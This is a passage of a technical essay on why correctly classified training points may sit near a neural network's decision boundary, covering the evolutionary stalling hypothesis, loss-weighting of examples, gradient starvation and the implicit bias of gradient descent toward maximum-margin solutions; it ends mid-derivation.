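# How Correctly Classified Training Points Shape a Neural Network's Decision Boundary, and What This Means for Adversarial Examples

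## The hypothesis and the ideas it rests on

A neural network can label every picture in its training set correctly and still mislabel one of them after a deliberately chosen change too small to notice. An input altered this way is called an adversarial example. One explanation involves the training process. In *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks with BANG*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) proposed that a training picture nearly stops influencing the network once the network classifies it correctly, so the picture stays only just on the right side of the boundary between right and wrong answers. They named this evolutionary stalling.

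The puzzle is a little older. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, trained several small networks on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel grey images of handwritten digits. Two of these networks made no errors on their training images and misclassified only 1.64% and 1.54% of new ones. The researchers then searched for the smallest change to each training image that would produce a wrong answer. These changes reduced accuracy on the training set from 100% to 0%. The average root-mean-square change per pixel was 0.058 for one network and 0.065 for the other, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. For AlexNet, a much larger network for photographs, the average over 64 images was about 0.0065.

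Random noise does far less damage than adversarial perturbations. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, more than one and a half times the size of those perturbations, neither of the two digit networks made any errors. So misclassified inputs lie close to the original images, but only in particular directions. This surprised people because many had assumed that a network that had learned to classify an image would also correctly classify everything very close to it.

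The pattern also holds in more modern networks. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, studied 100 correctly classified test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each image they looked for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for fifty directions. In an ordinarily trained network, the perturbations became visible only beyond about the fiftieth direction. Fifty is a lot of directions, but few compared with the 3,072 numbers that make up a CIFAR-10 image, which fits with random noise being mostly harmless.

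### Scores, loss and gradient steps

A classifier takes an input, here a list of pixel values, and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The logit margin of an example is the logit of its correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, so it is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits tie.

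Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns pixels into scores. A loss function measures how badly the network does on an example. The usual choice for image classifiers is the cross-entropy loss: turn the scores into probabilities, then take minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. With two classes and a logit margin m, this comes to

loss = log(1 + e^(−m)).

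The loss is about 0.69 at a logit margin of 0, about 0.007 at a margin of 5, and about 5 at a margin of −5. It never reaches zero, however large the margin grows.

The training algorithm takes a batch of examples and asks, for each one, how its loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The answer is that example's gradient. The algorithm averages the gradients over the batch and moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction:

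new weights = old weights − step size × average gradient.

Each example contributes one term to the average gradient, and an example with a tiny gradient contributes almost nothing. But the network uses the same weights for every example, so a step driven mostly by one image's gradient also moves the boundary around the others.

### Two kinds of margin

The input margin is the distance from an input to the decision boundary in a stated norm (a way of measuring the size of a change). *MMA Training* (2018) describes it as the length of the "shortest successful perturbation". A correctly classified image has an adversarial example within a given distance only if its input margin is no larger than that distance. The stalling hypothesis is hard to judge in large part because it is a claim about input margins, while the loss depends on the logits.

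Suppose each input consists of just two numbers, so that we can plot it on a sheet of paper. Circles lie mostly to the left, triangles mostly to the right, and the decision boundary is a curve between them. A circle's input margin is its shortest distance to the curve, and its logit margin is the score for "circle" minus the score for "triangle". If we plot this difference in scores as height, the sheet becomes a relief map and the curve becomes a coastline at height zero. A circle with a larger logit margin can have a smaller input margin, since a circle on the edge of a cliff can be a hundred metres up and one step from the sea, while a circle on a gentle plain can be two metres up and a kilometre inland.

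The slope connects them. Write m(x) for the logit margin at input x and g for its gradient with respect to the input, which records how fast m changes as each pixel changes. For a small perturbation d,

m(x + d) ≈ m(x) + g · d.

The quickest way to bring this down to zero is to walk straight downhill, against g. The length of the walk is then

input margin ≈ m(x) / ‖g‖,

where ‖g‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the gradient. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) uses this kind of approximation because nobody can feasibly compute the exact distance to a curved boundary in a deep network. It works well if the ground slopes evenly all the way to the coast, and less well otherwise. The common alternative is to run an attack and measure how far it had to go. That gives an upper bound, since a better attack might have found a shorter route.

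A large logit margin therefore doesn't determine the distance to the boundary unless the slope is also known, and in high dimensions the slope can be steep even if no single pixel matters much. For example, if a 784-pixel image has a logit margin of 5, and turning any one pixel from black to white would shift the margin by 0.5 at the current slope, then no single pixel can change the answer. But ‖g‖ is 0.5 × √784 = 14, so the boundary is only about 0.36 away in Euclidean distance. Spread evenly, that is about 1.3% of the brightness range per pixel.

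Multiplying all the scores by ten increases an example's logit margin without changing its distance to the boundary. Height and slope both grow tenfold, so their ratio stays the same, and the boundary does not move. But if the logit margin rises from 1 to 10 in this way, the example's loss falls from about 0.31 to about 0.00005. Training can therefore reduce the loss almost to zero without moving the boundary farther from the example.

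Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, warn against using logit margins as a stand-in for input margins. The substitution is safe only if there is a limit on how fast the scores can change with the input. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) sets out the standard argument. If the vector of scores never changes by more than L times the change in the input, then the difference between two scores never changes by more than √2 × L times that change, so a logit margin of m guarantees a Euclidean input margin of at least m / (√2 × L). For ordinary networks, this guaranteed margin can be too small to be useful. Szegedy and colleagues computed such limits for the eight weight layers of AlexNet, and their product is roughly 800,000. That is a worst case, and a large limit does not prove that adversarial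 examples exist.

In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) compared the two margins across a range of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. In most of these networks, images with larger logit margins also tended to have larger input margins, with a correlation of up to 0.86, but in two the link was weak. All the networks had gone through some form of robust training, mostly adversarial training, in which a network is trained on inputs perturbed to raise the loss. The stalling hypothesis is about ordinary training, where these correlations may not hold.

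### From a suspicion about training to a hypothesis

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, had already attributed adversarial examples to training. They attacked four small MNIST networks, three of which fitted the training set perfectly, and succeeded on at least 99.6% of images for each network. They then placed an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input, in front of the classifier to clean up the perturbed images, and this repaired most of the damage. But when they attacked the autoencoder and classifier as a single network, they needed smaller perturbations than before. For the convolutional network, the type most common in image recognition, the average perturbation fell from 0.095 to 0.038.

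They concluded that the sensitivity had more to do with "intrinsic deficiencies in the training procedure and objective function" than with how the layers fit together. They thought training should produce a flat region around each training example, where small changes to the input do not change the output. When they added a penalty on sensitivity to the training objective of their smallest network, the average distortion needed to fool it rose from 0.084 to 0.107, but its test error also rose, from 1.8% to 2.3%, and the attack still succeeded every time. This is modest evidence from one easy dataset, though Paiton and colleagues later found a similar result on CIFAR-10, where the training method affected the distance to the boundary much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. Neither result shows which part of training is responsible.

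Rozsa and colleagues offered a candidate, and credited Gu and Rigazio with the general idea. Their argument starts from a batch in the middle of training, with some examples right and others wrong. The wrong ones have larger gradients, so most of each weight update goes into fixing them. An example that is already right can do little more than keep the boundary roughly where it was when the example first became right. It never gets to flatten and widen the region around itself, and so, in their words, such examples "can end up being stuck close to the decision boundary". ("Evolutionary" here refers to the gradual change of the weights during training and has nothing to do with evolutionary algorithms.)

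Flattening and widening are different, though the formula above relates them. A flatter region has a smaller slope, which increases the input margin if the logit margin stays the same. An example's input margin could also increase if its logit margin rose while the slope stayed the same. The hypothesis requires that the input margin can increase little, if at all, in either way.

Rozsa and colleagues presented this as an intuition and did not derive it mathematically. Their experiments measured robustness on test images, mainly to test BANG, a training method that increases the contribution of correctly classified examples. Later accounts also state the idea more strongly. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) summarises it as training samples that "stop contributing" to the loss once they are correctly classified. Rozsa and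 colleagues claimed only that the contribution is reduced, which is easier to defend because the cross-entropy loss never reaches zero.

### Four claims inside the hypothesis

The argument from gradients to vulnerability contains four claims, each of which could be false even if the ones before it were true.

1. Correctly classified training examples receive small gradients.
2. Because their gradients are small, they hardly affect the decision boundary.
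3. Because they hardly affect the boundary, they stay close to it.
4. This closeness explains why accurate networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples.

The claim about small gradients is the easiest to check, since it depends largely on the loss function. Rozsa and colleagues judge "small" by comparing correct examples with incorrect ones in the same batch, but a network that has fitted its whole training set has no incorrect examples left for this comparison.

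Even if each correctly classified example contributes little, together they can have a large effect on the boundary. In a network that gets 99% of its training set right, correct examples outnumber incorrect ones by 99 to 1. If each correct example contributed a fiftieth as much as an incorrect one, and their contributions all pointed the same way, the correct examples' total contribution would still be about twice as large. A direct test would remove correct examples, or change how much they count, and see whether the boundary moves.

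The idea that the boundary stays close to these examples has some support. If training moves in very small steps, the boundary must pass through an example at the moment it goes from wrong to right, so its input margin starts at zero. What happens next is less clear, because updates made for other examples keep moving the boundary. They might move it far from an example that no longer affects the updates itself, or bring it back. Settling this requires measuring input margins throughout training.

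The explanatory claim needs the most support. Training images could all be near the boundary for some reason unrelated to stalling, and researchers have proposed many other causes for adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), for instance, points out that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness. The claim must also cover new images, because an attacker will usually perturb an image the network has never seen. A stalled boundary around the training images explains that attack only if new images end up near the boundary for the same reason.

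## How much each training example contributes to a weight update

Most of the claim that correctly classified examples receive small gradients follows from the formula for the loss. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss log(1 + e^(−m)) depends on the network only through the logit margin m. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the network's weights θ is the slope of the loss in m times the gradient of m itself:

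gradient of the loss = −1/(1 + e^m) × ∂m/∂θ.

A training step moves against the gradient, which cancels the minus sign, so the example pushes the network in the direction ∂m/∂θ, where its own logit margin grows fastest. The factor 1/(1 + e^m), called the example weight, scales this push. It is separate from the network's weights θ and equals 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

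| Logit margin | Probability of the correct class | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |

A network with more than two classes gets its probabilities from the softmax function, which exponentiates every score and divides by the total. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Well-Classified Examples are Underestimated in Classification with Deep Neural Networks*, wrote the resulting gradient in terms of the gaps between the correct class's score and each of the others. If f_y is the score of the correct class and f_k the score of a rival class with probability p_k, the example pushes the network in the direction

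sum over rival classes k of p_k × ∂(f_y − f_k)/∂θ.

The most probable rival class gets the most weight. The rivals' probabilities p_k add up to 1 − p, so the total weight is still 1 − p, as with two classes, but the logit margin alone no longer determines it. For example, if a ten-class network gives the correct class a logit lead of 2 over nine tied rivals, the weight is 0.55, compared with 0.12 for a single rival, even though the example is correctly classified in both cases.

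Zhao and colleagues concluded that cross-entropy does less to enlarge a margin as p approaches 1. The claim about small gradients is therefore true for confident examples.

An example's weight falls gradually as the network grows more confident in the correct class, with no sudden drop when the example becomes correctly classified. As the two-class margin goes from −0.1 to 0.1, the weight falls from 0.525 to 0.475, so an example that has only just crossed the boundary still has about half the maximum weight. Rozsa and colleagues are right that an example's contribution falls after the network classifies it correctly, but the cause is growing confidence.

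An example's weight falls to 0.0067 only when its logit margin reaches 5, so such an example can be close to the decision boundary only if the margin changes steeply between the two. Where the margin changes gradually, an example near the boundary still has a large weight, and training still pushes strongly to increase its margin. This complicates the idea that training leaves examples stranded just past the boundary. A tiny weight also doesn't show how far away the boundary is, because multiplying all the logits by the same factor greater than 1 shrinks a correctly classified example's weight without moving the boundary.

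### Many small contributions against a few large ones

If the network gets 10 examples wrong in a batch of 1,000, each with a logit margin of −2, and 990 right, each with a margin of 5, the wrong examples have a total weight of 10 × 0.88 = 8.8. The correct ones have a total weight of 990 × 0.0067 = 6.6. One wrong example has about 130 times the weight of one correct example, but the correct examples together have about three quarters of the total weight of the wrong ones.

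The comparison depends heavily on how confident the network is. If the correctly classified examples had a margin of 4, their total would be about 18, twice that of the misclassified examples. With a margin of 7, their total would be 0.9. The two totals would be equal at a margin of about 4.7.

Adding up the examples' weights also assumes that every example pushes in the same direction and that ∂m/∂θ has the same length for all of them. If the lengths are all 1 but the directions are at right angles to each other, the combined push of n examples grows with √n instead of n. The wrong examples then contribute a vector of length √10 × 0.88 = 2.8 and the correct ones a vector of length √990 × 0.0067 = 0.21, a ratio of 13 to 1, whereas the simple sums were nearly equal. If examples push in opposite directions, their total could be even smaller.

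In a linear classifier, the logit margin is m = y(θ · x), where y is +1 or −1 depending on the class, so ∂m/∂θ is the input multiplied by its label. Two similar images of the same class give nearly the same vector, so their contributions to the weight update add up. If the images belong to opposite classes, such as a 4 and a 9 in sloppy handwriting, the vectors are nearly opposite and largely cancel. Images with no bright pixels in common give vectors at right angles, so training on one doesn't change the other's margin.

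Deep networks are more complicated, but the same test works. A small step along one example's negative gradient changes another example's loss by roughly minus the step size times the dot product of their gradients, so the step lowers both losses when the dot product is positive. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) describes several measures based on this agreement, as well as work arguing that gradient descent amplifies directions that many examples' gradients share. According to *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (2025), the gradients of easy examples probably align well with the overall gradient. If so, the contributions of the correctly classified examples in a batch are closer to adding up than to being at right angles to one another, though this alignment doesn't guarantee that they dominate the overall gradient.

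An example's weight changes as the network trains, so a correctly classified example that has almost no influence now can regain it when the network becomes less sure of it. If an update for a misclassified example moves the boundary and cuts a nearby correct example's margin from 5 to 2, the correct example's weight rises about eighteenfold, and its updates start to move the boundary back.

In object detection, the small contributions of easy examples have added up to a practical problem. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, worked on detectors that examine around 100,000 candidate locations per image, almost all of them empty background. With roughly a thousand background locations for every object, the easy background examples made up most of the loss and dominated the gradient. Rozsa and colleagues thought that examples the network already handled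 well had too little influence, but here they had too much. Ordinary image classification is rarely so imbalanced, but it does have many correctly classified examples late in training.

### How other losses weight examples

Other losses also give each example a weight, defined as minus the slope of the loss in m. The perceptron rule, an early training rule for linear classifiers, updates only on mistakes. With the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which support vector machines use, an example contributes to updates until its margin reaches 1. Squared loss commonly penalises either the distance of the margin from a target, here ½(1 − m)², or the distance of the probability from 1, here (1 − p)². Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues devised for their background problem, multiplies the cross-entropy loss by (1 − p)^γ. They found that γ = 2 worked best.

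| Loss | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (a tie counts as wrong) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 |
| Squared, on the margin | 3 | 1 | −1 | −4 | −9 |
| Squared, on the probability | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.00009 | 0.000000004 |
| Focal, γ = 2 | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.0049 | 0.0000009 | below 10⁻¹² |

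Evolutionary stalling in its strongest form describes the perceptron well. An example stops contributing as soon as it is classified correctly, wherever the boundary is, and once every example is correct the updates stop altogether. The hinge loss delays this until the margin reaches 1, so it differs from the perceptron at margins between 0 and 1, a difference the table doesn't show. Cross-entropy never stops pushing the margin higher. Squared loss on the margin also keeps correct examples contributing, but it pulls their margins back once they overshoot the target, so a very confident correct example can have more influence than a misclassified one.

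Squared loss on the probability reduces the weight of badly wrong examples as well as that of confident correct ones. An example with a margin of −10 has a weight of about 0.00009, so the network barely responds to its worst mistakes. This did no harm on MNIST, where Zhao and colleagues reached 99.56% accuracy with squared loss and 99.42% with cross-entropy. The difference is small and the dataset is easy, but the result suggests that a loss can give confident correct examples even less weight than cross-entropy does and still produce an accurate classifier.

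Lin and colleagues note that focal loss is 100 times smaller than cross-entropy at p = 0.9 and about 1,000 times smaller at p = 0.968. The example weight falls less, by a factor of about 35 at p = 0.9, because raising p also reduces the loss by shrinking the factor (1 − p)². Focal loss helped them train a detector that beat the best previous single-model results on COCO, a standard object-detection benchmark. This is evidence that focal loss improves accuracy under extreme class imbalance, but it doesn't show how focal loss affects input margins.

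Zhao and colleagues took the opposite approach, using a loss that keeps the two-class weight at 1 for every margin, one of several losses meant to enlarge margins. They also noticed that the falling weights under cross-entropy shrink the gradients and so shorten the steps, much as lowering the learning rate would. Some of the decline therefore helps training settle at the end, and a loss that removes it may need a lower learning rate to compensate.

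### Measured gradient norms

The formula for the weight leaves out the other factor, ∂m/∂θ, which might vary so much between examples that the weight hardly matters. Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018), in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, provide the clearest evidence that this factor usually doesn't vary that much. They wanted to speed up training by sampling examples with large gradients more often, but computing a separate gradient for every example takes a lot of computation. They argued that standard initialisation and normalisation methods make the signals inside a network similar in size across examples, so most of the variation in gradient size comes from the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's outputs.

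For cross-entropy, that last-layer gradient is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct class's entry. Its length is always between 1 and about 1.41 times the example weight, 1 − p. Katharopoulos and Fleuret trained a residual network, a deep convolutional network with shortcut connections, on CIFAR-100. Every 3,000 updates, they compared their fast estimate with exact gradient norms on a sample of 1,024 images, and found an almost perfect correlation. The loss predicted the gradient norms much less well, except where gradients were very small. This makes sense because the loss keeps growing on badly wrong examples while the weight levels off. When the margin goes from −5 to −10, the loss doubles, but the weight rises only from 0.993 to 0.99995.

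They also reported that the norms are roughly equal across examples in the first iterations of training, before the network has learned anything, and that the network handles many examples properly after a few epochs (passes through the training set). They wrote that most of these "could be ignored at that point without impacting the final model". Their method instead visits examples with small gradients less often and scales up their contribution when it does, so the average update stays the same. Within a fixed training time, this cut the CIFAR-10 test error from 8.7% to 7.9%. The result shows that a network can visit these examples less often without becoming less accurate, but the experiment did not test removing them entirely.

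A small gradient doesn't always mean that the network's answer is correct. *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017) found examples in Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated text, that had a high loss but a very small gradient. The likely cause was the recurrent network's tanh units, whose output goes flat for large inputs, so that changing the weights makes almost no difference. Here ∂m/∂θ was small but the example weight was not, so the network barely learned from these examples even though its answers were wrong.

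*Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (2025) examined how per-example gradient norms change in two image classifiers, a vision transformer and a convolutional network called ConvNeXt, on CIFAR-10. When training overfitted, gradient norm correlated strongly with accuracy on the training set (R = 0.90) but only weakly with accuracy on held-out images (R = 0.24). Small gradients therefore indicate that the network has fitted its training data, but they are weak evidence of how it will classify new images, let alone deliberately perturbed ones.

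The most detailed evidence comes from *Sample-Adaptive Zeroth-Order Post-Training* (2026), in which Wan, Li and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 350 million parameters, on six text classification tasks. Their training method estimated weight updates from changes in the loss, but at checkpoints they also computed the exact gradient norm for every training example. In all six tasks, the 10% of examples with the largest gradients accounted for a growing share of the total during training.

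Wan and colleagues also followed four individual examples from a sentiment task, measuring each one's gradient norm as a multiple of the average:

| Example | At the start | After 20,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Goes from wrong to correct | 3.113 | 0.230 |
| Stays wrong | 2.863 | 11.170 |
| Goes from correct to wrong | 0.805 | 10.930 |

The fourth example was classified correctly and had a low norm throughout. These norms are multiples of a moving average, so one example's norm can change because other examples' gradients change. But Wan and colleagues checked the example that went from correct to wrong, a review containing both "amateurish" and "a minor treat", and found that its gradient had also grown in absolute terms. These results fit the formula's prediction that an example's influence falls as the network gets it right and rises again if the network starts getting it wrong. However,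 four hand-picked examples don't establish a rule, and fine-tuning a language model is very different from training an image classifier from scratch. Over the whole sentiment dataset, the rank correlation between norms at the start and after 20,000 updates was only 0.52, and on a question-classification task it was 0.12, so an example with a small gradient early on will often have a relatively large one later.

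### Gradient starvation

So far the concern has been what an example loses when its gradient shrinks. The network may also lose something, because the same example could have taught it more than one thing. Suppose an image has two useful features, x₁ and x₂, each positive when it points to the correct class, and the logit margin is m = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The push on w₂ is then

x₂/(1 + e^m).

At the start, with m = 0, the push on w₂ is 0.5 × x₂. If the network learns the first feature quickly and m reaches 5 before w₂ has moved much, the push drops to 0.0067 × x₂, about 75 times smaller. The second feature is just as informative as before, but using it more would barely reduce the loss on this example.

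Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, studied this effect by training a small network on points forming two interlocking half-moons on a plane. When the classes overlapped slightly in the horizontal direction, the network learned a curved boundary that followed the moons. When they shifted the moons just enough for a straight line to separate them, with a gap of 0.1, the network relied on the horizontal position and ignored the vertical one. Its training loss was close to zero and its predictions were confident, but the boundary passed very close to the data. Training for longer didn't help, nor did dropout, weight decay, a different optimiser or a different architecture.

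This is the closest thing to evolutionary stalling in the theory of cross-entropy, and it adds a role for features, which Rozsa and colleagues' argument lacks. Correct examples end up near the boundary here because the network has stopped learning the features that would let the boundary bend away from them. The examples' low weights are connected to the nearby boundary through the features that the network learned first.

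The mathematical version needs some simplifications. Pezeshki and colleagues considered a very wide network with two classes, whose outputs change almost linearly as its weights change. They split what it can learn into independent directions, which they call features, each with a strength s. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger reduces the trained network's response to feature 2, which they write as z₂*:

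dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0.

They proved that this happens under cross-entropy with a little weight decay, whenever feature 1 is the stronger of the two and the examples mix the features slightly. The proof tracks a variable for each training example whose optimal value is the example weight, 1/(1 + e^m). However, the theorem describes the end of training. As *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out, it does not explicitly show gradients shrinking over the iterations, so the intuitive explanation about timing remains an interpretation of the result.

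A starved feature may still be present in the network, since a negative derivative only means a weaker response. In 2020, Shah and colleagues joined MNIST digits to CIFAR photographs so that either half was enough to determine the label, and found that trained networks based their predictions entirely on the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisited the test and found that networks generally pick up on the photograph if the analysis keeps only their top-ranked components. So the network may contain the harder feature even when that feature has little effect on its output. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that starvation can be useful. If the dominant feature works equally well on new data, ignoring the others protects the network against overfitting.

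Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the size of the scores. With two classes the loss becomes log(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2)m², where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the example weight becomes

1/(1 + e^m) − λm.

With λ = 0.01, this reaches zero at a margin of about 3.4 and is negative beyond it, so training lowers the margins of overconfident examples. Every example now has the same target margin. A network that uses only the horizontal position can't easily reach that target for points at many different horizontal positions, so training encourages it to learn the vertical feature too. On the half-moons, the network learned a curved boundary with a much larger input margin.

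Pezeshki and colleagues then tried the method on images, averaging over ten runs:

| Test | Cross-entropy | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial images | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial images | 14.3% | 24.9% |
| Coloured MNIST, colours reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| CelebA, worst-performing group | 40.35% | 83.24% |

Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images hardly changed, at 92.8% and 92.9%. The adversarial images came from projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated small steps to raise the loss while keeping the total change to the image within a size limit. PGD was the only attack in the comparison, and it can miss adversarial examples that other attacks find, so the 67.7% figure is best read as an upper limit on robust accuracy. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) tested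 published defences with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported.

The other two tests involve misleading shortcuts. In Coloured MNIST, a digit's colour predicts its label in training but mostly predicts the wrong one at test time. Spectral decoupling didn't stop the network from learning colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, accuracy was 9.4% with or without the method. With the method, however, the network also learned shape and was less certain about colour. The researchers tuned all the methods in this test with access to the test conditions, which they say is not a fair assumption in general. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and the group with the lowest accuracy was blond men, who make up 0.85% of the training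 images. Spectral decoupling improved accuracy for this group, but average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%, and the method needed a modified penalty with four separately tuned settings.

Unlike BANG, which increases the contributions of correctly classified examples, spectral decoupling shrinks them and eventually reverses them. If both methods do move the boundary away from the data, small gradients on correct examples can't be the only reason the boundary was close to the data.

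## What training does once every example is correct

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, all further weight updates come from correctly classified examples. If these hardly affect the decision boundary, as the second claim in the stalling hypothesis requires, the boundary should stay roughly where it is. In linear classifiers, which are simple enough to check this exactly, the boundary keeps moving, but so slowly that it can look as if it has stopped.

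For a linear classifier with weights w, label y = ±1 and, for now, no constant term, the logit margin is m = y(w · x) and the boundary passes through the origin. At large margins the example weight is almost exactly e^(−m), so a correct example with a margin of 5 has about 150 times the example weight of one with a margin of 10. If w doubles in length without changing direction, the boundary stays where it is, but the margins become 10 and 20 and the ratio rises to about 22,000. Both example weights are now tiny, and the example with the smaller margin accounts for nearly all of their total.

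The score of a linear classifier changes equally fast everywhere, so an example with logit margin m has an input margin of exactly m/‖w‖. The example with the smallest logit margin is therefore also the nearest to the boundary, so late in training the correct examples nearest to the boundary determine almost the whole update.

### Convergence to the maximum margin

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where these updates lead. They assumed that some w classifies every training example correctly, and that training uses the cross-entropy loss with a small, fixed step size. From any starting point, the weights after t steps are

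w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a logit margin of at least 1, and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. Since the input margin is m/‖w‖, the shortest such vector also puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. This is the maximum-margin solution, which a support vector machine finds directly. The cross-entropy loss has no term for distance to the boundary, so the tendency toward this solution comes from the training algorithm, an effect known as implicit bias.

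Once every example is correct, making w longer always reduces the loss, so no finite w minimises it. Training therefore makes w grow without limit, and every logit margin goes to infinity. As w grows, the gradient approaches a sum, with positive coefficients, of the examples with the smallest margin, which are called the support vectors. The weights are the starting point plus all the past updates, and the starting point matters less and less, so the direction of w also becomes a positive combination of support vectors. If a vector has this form and gives the support vectors a margin of exactly 1 and all other examples a larger one, it satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for the shortest vector with all margins at least 1. For this problem, only that shortest vector satisfies them.

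The margin grows logarithmically because the example weights shrink as it grows. With a single training example of length 1 and a step size η, each step adds about η × e^(−m) to the margin m, so e^m grows by about η per step. After t steps, m is roughly log(ηt) and the loss is roughly 1/(ηt).

The second claim is therefore false for linear classifiers. Although correct examples have tiny gradients, they move the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. A weaker version of the claim is true, because a correct example that is not a support vector does not affect the boundary's final position.

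The slow convergence is more favourable to the hypothesis. The remainder ρ(t) stays about the same size while the main term grows like log t, so the error in the boundary's direction shrinks only like 1/log t, as does the gap between the current input margin and the best possible one. Halving the error means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million, and halving it again takes a trillion. The loss falls much faster, like 1/t, so training can look finished because the loss is practically zero when much of the improvement in the margin is still to come.

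The steep fall in example weight, which Rozsa and colleagues blamed for stalling, also causes this convergence. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) considered losses whose example weight falls more slowly. If it fell like 1/m², an example with a margin of 5 would have 4 times the weight of one with a margin of 10, and the ratio would still be 4 after w doubled in length. Distant examples would therefore keep a fixed share of the gradient as w grew, and Nacson and colleagues showed that training with such losses need not reach the maximum margin. The hinge loss generally doesn't reach it either without an added penalty on the weights, because its updates stop at a solution that depends on the starting point. Nacson and colleagues also found that, among the losses they analysed, those with an exponential tail, including cross-entropy, converge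 fastest at a fixed step size, though they say they have no intuitive explanation for this.

The choice of optimiser also affects which solution training approaches. In experiments by Soudry and colleagues, gradient descent with momentum and Adam both classified every training point correctly. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, did not change the solution that training approached. Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, still had not reached the maximum-margin solution after two million passes through a small two-dimensional dataset.

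The theorem extends to more than two classes, but it covers deep networks only in special cases, such as when training adjusts a single layer and the units eventually stop switching on and off. To see whether ordinary networks behave similarly, Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, far longer than usual:

| Epoch | Training error | Training loss | Length of last layer's weights | Validation error | Validation loss |
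|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 0.1 | 13.6 | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 0.07% | 0.002 | 20.3 | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 0.0001 | 25.9 | 8.92% | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 0.00003 | 27.54 | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The weights grew roughly logarithmically, as in the linear theory. The theory also predicts the rise in validation loss, which looks like overfitting. As the weights grow, the margins of the images that the network still misclassifies become more negative, which raises the loss on those images. Validation error fell by only 0.2 percentage points after epoch 400, and the table doesn't include input margins. The network clearly kept changing after it had fitted the training set, but this experiment doesn't show whether its boundary moved away from the training images.

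### Two neurons and two points

A neural network might avoid the slow rate, since its non-linear units could let the boundary jump to the right place while the weights are still growing. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, tested this on about the smallest network possible. It has one input x and two ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative:

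score(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂).

The training set has two points, x = 1 in class +1 and x = −1 in class −1, so the best boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from each. A positive score means class +1. The loss is the average of e^(−m) over the two points, where m is a point's margin, and it behaves like cross-entropy when the margins are large.

Once the network classifies both points correctly, each neuron specialises after a limited number of steps. The first then responds only to x = 1 and the second only to x = −1. The logit margins of the two points become

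m₊ = w₁ + b₁ and m₋ = b₂ − w₂,

and each step of gradient descent with step size η makes these changes:

- w₁ and b₁ both increase by ½η × e^(−m₊)
- w₂ decreases, and b₂ increases, by ½η × e^(−m₋)

The updates balance because the point with the smaller logit margin gets the larger push. If m₋ is behind, it grows faster until it has nearly caught up, and from then on the two margins rise together. But equal logit margins do not put the boundary halfway between the points. Because w₁ and b₁ always change by the same amount, their difference never changes. Nor does the sum of w₂ and b₂, since one falls by as much as the other rises. These two fixed quantities preserve a trace of the starting weights. Combined with m₊ = m₋, they imply that b₂ − b₁ settles at

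c = ½(w₁ − b₁ + w₂ + b₂), calculated from the starting values.

The boundary is where the two neurons' outputs cancel:

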